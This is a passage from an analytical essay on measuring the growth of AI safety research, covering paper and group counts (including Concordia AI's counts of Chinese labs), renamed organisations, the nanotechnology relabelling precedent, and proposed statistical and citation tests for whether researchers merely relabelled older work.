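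The 2019 share is very uncertain because it comes from nine papers, but the 2026 share is below its 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 86%. The team describes the tracked organisations' share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. Subtracting the 2019 and 2026 figures from the overall total leaves about 445 linked papers out of 1,320 for the years in between, or roughly a third, and the share then halved in 2026.

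The number of linked papers is a lower bound. The team could find only organisations on its list, which was compiled from memory and existing directories and is likely to be least complete for the newest ones. It could also miss acknowledgements deep in an appendix. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Conferences remove names and acknowledgements from papers under review, so some of the sudden drop in 2026 might also be due to missing links if the team retrieved early versions of some papers.

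These errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. A third of the 2026 papers is 318, so for that many to have a link, the team must have missed more than half of them.

The ranking of organisations depends heavily on the rule for assigning papers. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Mila has no entry in McAleese's technical table, which is notable even though the team admits it was lax in assigning papers to Mila.

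A paper from outside the tracked organisations could come from a doctoral student who chose the subject out of concern about AI, or from a security researcher who relabelled their work by adding a sentence about safety to the abstract. The three-conference team's data could help to distinguish these cases, because the team scored every safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it. If papers from outside the tracked organisations scored much lower than the rest, and their scores fell over time, relabelling would become a more plausible explanation for the growth.

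### Counting Chinese research groups

Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts research groups by what they publish, so it can include university labs without "safety" in their names. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that focused on frontier AI safety and had substantial Chinese authorship. A group qualified if at least one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually lead the research, on at least three papers.

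This rule is clear and easy to repeat, but strict. Concordia included only research on large models or on AI for science, and acknowledges that this excluded many safety papers about smaller models. As with the narrow counts of papers, a lab could therefore enter the count just by switching from image classifiers to chatbots.

Concordia found 11 groups in 2024, two fewer than in its October 2023 report, although the number of papers had risen from six a month to nearly 15. It had tightened its inclusion criteria, which removed five groups, and it also merged two groups and added four.

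By the 2026 edition, the number of groups had risen to 28, including 20 at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of papers rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. If Concordia changed its counting rule again between 2024 and 2026, that could explain part of the increase from 11 groups to 28.

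Even under a fixed rule for counting groups, the number of groups would rise as existing labs published more safety papers, because more of them would pass the threshold. For example, if 50 existing labs published an average of one safety paper a year each, with the papers spread among them at random, about four labs would reach a threshold of three papers in a year. If the average rose to three papers, about 29 labs would reach it. The number of qualifying groups would have grown about sevenfold while the number of papers tripled, without any new labs.

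Concordia's list overlaps very little with McAleese's. His technical table seems to include only one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, so it omits at least 10 of the 11 groups Concordia had identified a year earlier. The CHAI researcher also pointed out this gap.

Searching for groups by name would work particularly badly in China. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, so a lab with that name might work on either. A search could also miss labs that do safety work under other names. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which compares Chinese organisations with other governments' AI safety institutes, notes that safety is not the stated focus of Shanghai AI Lab, even though the lab has done highly relevant work. According to EconoTimes, the lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 report.

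### New names for existing groups

McAleese and Concordia don't separate groups founded to study safety from older groups that later began studying it, although their lists include cases that show why the distinction matters.

The four groups that Concordia added to its list in 2024 included Tsinghua University's Natural Language Processing Lab and Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab. These two labs' names suggest that they began with other subjects. They may have been new to safety research, but counting them as new labs would be wrong.

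The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from February 2025, and McAleese lists it with ten FTEs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of the UK, the US and other countries. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), leading Chinese institutions launched it together, so some of its staff may have done similar work at those institutions before. If so, the association adds less to the field than the ten FTEs suggest.

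The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, appears twice in McAleese's tables. He lists its technical research as closed in 2024 and its advocacy as a new organisation founded that year. Listing them separately is reasonable for tracking each kind of work, but a count of new organisations based on the tables would include the institute.

Renaming can also remove groups from a count. A 2026 search for organisations with "safety" in their names would miss the renamed British and American institutes, although McAleese's tables still include them.

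A census of new and renamed groups would have to start from the papers, as Concordia does, because a list of known safety organisations leaves out most of the relevant labs. It could work as follows:

1. Take a random sample of safety papers from 2025 and identify the group that led each one, usually through the last author.
2. Find archived copies of the group's website from 2021, 2023 and 2025, and record when "safety" or "alignment" first appears in its name or description.
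3. Record when the group was founded and what its leader published from 2018 to 2021.
4. Repeat the process for a sample of safety papers from 2021, to find groups that have since closed, moved to other subjects or dropped the word.

Each group could then go into one of four categories: founded after 2022, already working on safety before then, older but moved to safety from another subject, or older and changed only in how it describes its work. Founding dates and archived pages would settle most cases in the first category. A new group led by an established professor would still need a closer look, since the professor may be continuing an older research programme. Archived pages can't show whether an older group changed its subject or only its description, so that decision depends on the group's papers.

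### The precedent of nanotechnology

Researchers faced the same question about nanotechnology in the 2000s, after governments had made it a priority and funded it heavily. The original idea, inspired by the physicist Richard Feynman and popularised by the writer K. Eric Drexler, was to build tiny machines atom by atom. In *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, complained that scientists were instead doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and "dressing" it up with the name.

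Scientists had an incentive to relabel their work. *Selling science* (2015) examined nanotechnology grants that the US National Science Foundation awarded between 1976 and 2005, and its results supported the idea that the projects receiving the most money balanced resembling established work with standing out from it. A funded label can help with both, because it connects a project to a recognised field and makes it sound new. However, the study doesn't show how many scientists had changed only their wording.

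Several teams investigated whether nanotechnology was really a new field, and their answers depended on what they measured. Meyer and Persson (1998) found that 24% of papers with "nano" in the title appeared in interdisciplinary journals, and concluded that the field was exceptionally interdisciplinary. Schummer (2004) objected that a physics paper doesn't become interdisciplinary by appearing in *Nature*. He also pointed out that a title search for "nano" missed work on quantum dots and fullerenes, which everyone agreed was nanotechnology.

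Schummer recorded each author's university department for over 600 papers from eight nanotechnology journals. In 63.5% of the papers, all the authors came from a single discipline. Collaboration across disciplines was only slightly more common than in an ordinary chemistry journal. He concluded that nanotechnology consisted of separate fields, such as "nano-physics" and "nano-chemistry", with little connection between them.

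Leydesdorff (2006) found a similar pattern in citations. Nanotechnology journals did not yet cite one another much and mostly cited journals in established fields. But Rafols and Meyer (2007) studied five projects on molecular motors and found that the researchers used references and instruments from many disciplines, though their backgrounds were much less varied. Researchers can take up new ideas without changing department or finding new co-authors, so a test based only on affiliations may mistake real change for relabelling.

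*Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2013) examined the spread of terms beginning with "nano" and found signs that the growth of a shared vocabulary had a scientific basis. Even with decades of papers to analyse, the study could not fully separate this from the influence of policy and society, which suggests that text alone is unlikely to settle the question for AI safety.

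New instruments, such as the atomic force microscope, had also let scientists study and manipulate matter in previously impossible ways. So they had a financial reason to use the label and a scientific reason to change their work at about the same time. AI safety has the same problem, because capable language models gave researchers a new subject to study in the same years that funding and public attention increased.

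### Testing for relabelling in AI safety

The nanotechnology studies mostly compared papers or journals at a single point in time. Tracking individual researchers before and after 2022 would be a stronger test, and the public data on conference papers would be a good starting point.

A team could take everyone who wrote a safety paper between 2023 and 2025 and look up what they published between 2019 and 2021. Some had already worked on safety, some had worked on other subjects and some had published nothing. If each paper's credit is split equally among its authors, the growth in safety papers divides exactly into these three parts:

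$$\Delta S = \Delta S_{\text{established}} + S_{\text{switched}} + S_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the increase in safety papers, and $\Delta S_{\text{established}}$ is the change in output from people who had worked on safety in the earlier period, including the loss from those who stopped. The other two terms are the later safety output of people who switched from another subject and of people new to research. Only the people who switched can have relabelled their own earlier work. In a hypothetical example, safety papers rise from 50 to 750, and people who switched account for 350 of the 700 additional papers. If half of those 350 were old work under a new name, relabelling by individuals would explain a quarter of the growth.

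The search for earlier papers would have to go well beyond the conferences in the count, since most people who first appear in a collection have published elsewhere. It would also have to cover each person's research group, because a student who started in 2023 has no earlier papers but may be continuing a project that a supervisor began in 2018 under another name. Repeating the analysis for last authors only would catch many of these cases.

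The next step is to compare the text of the switchers' earlier and later papers. The team would first delete words such as "safety", "alignment" and "trustworthy", so that the label itself doesn't affect the comparison. It could then use a language model to measure the distance $d$ between each person's earlier and later work. Everyone in machine learning has changed direction to some extent since 2022, so the distance means little without a comparison group of similar researchers who never adopted the label:

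$$D = \bar{d}_{\text{switched}} - \bar{d}_{\text{comparison}}$$

A clearly positive $D$ would mean that people who began to write about safety changed their research more than their peers, which would be good evidence of new work. A $D$ near zero would be consistent with relabelling but wouldn't prove it. A move from image attacks to jailbreaks, for example, might be no larger than other researchers' moves to language models, but could still matter more for safety. Comparing the methods, the systems studied and the harms described separately would therefore help, as would having people read a sample of the papers without knowing which came first.

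Citations provide a partly independent check on relabelling, because people who take up a new subject usually start to cite its literature. If a researcher's safety papers rely on the same literature as their previous work, with two or three well-known safety papers added to the introduction, the subject has probably changed less than the abstracts suggest. Papers cited for methods or comparisons are more informative than those cited in the opening paragraph. Any increase in safety citations also needs a comparison group, because there were far more safety papers to cite in 2025 than in 2021.

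The three-conference team has suggested that future work map citations among the safety papers, including whether papers from safety organisations cite those from outside. If the two groups rarely cite each other, AI safety might resemble nanotechnology as Schummer described it, with several older fields sharing a name. Frequent citation in both directions would suggest that outside researchers are joining an existing field.

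A last test is what happens when a label stops being useful. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes a seminar at Lancaster University where social scientists asked whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if "nano" went out of fashion and began to hurt grant applications. The blogger's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work again.

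The renaming of the American and British AI safety institutes may already provide a test of relabelling. If researchers also replaced "safety" with "security" but kept the same methods, it would be more plausible that they had relabelled existing work as safety after 2022, though this would not show that the earlier work was unrelated to safety. If they returned to their old subjects, that would be better evidence that they had really changed subject, even if only temporarily.
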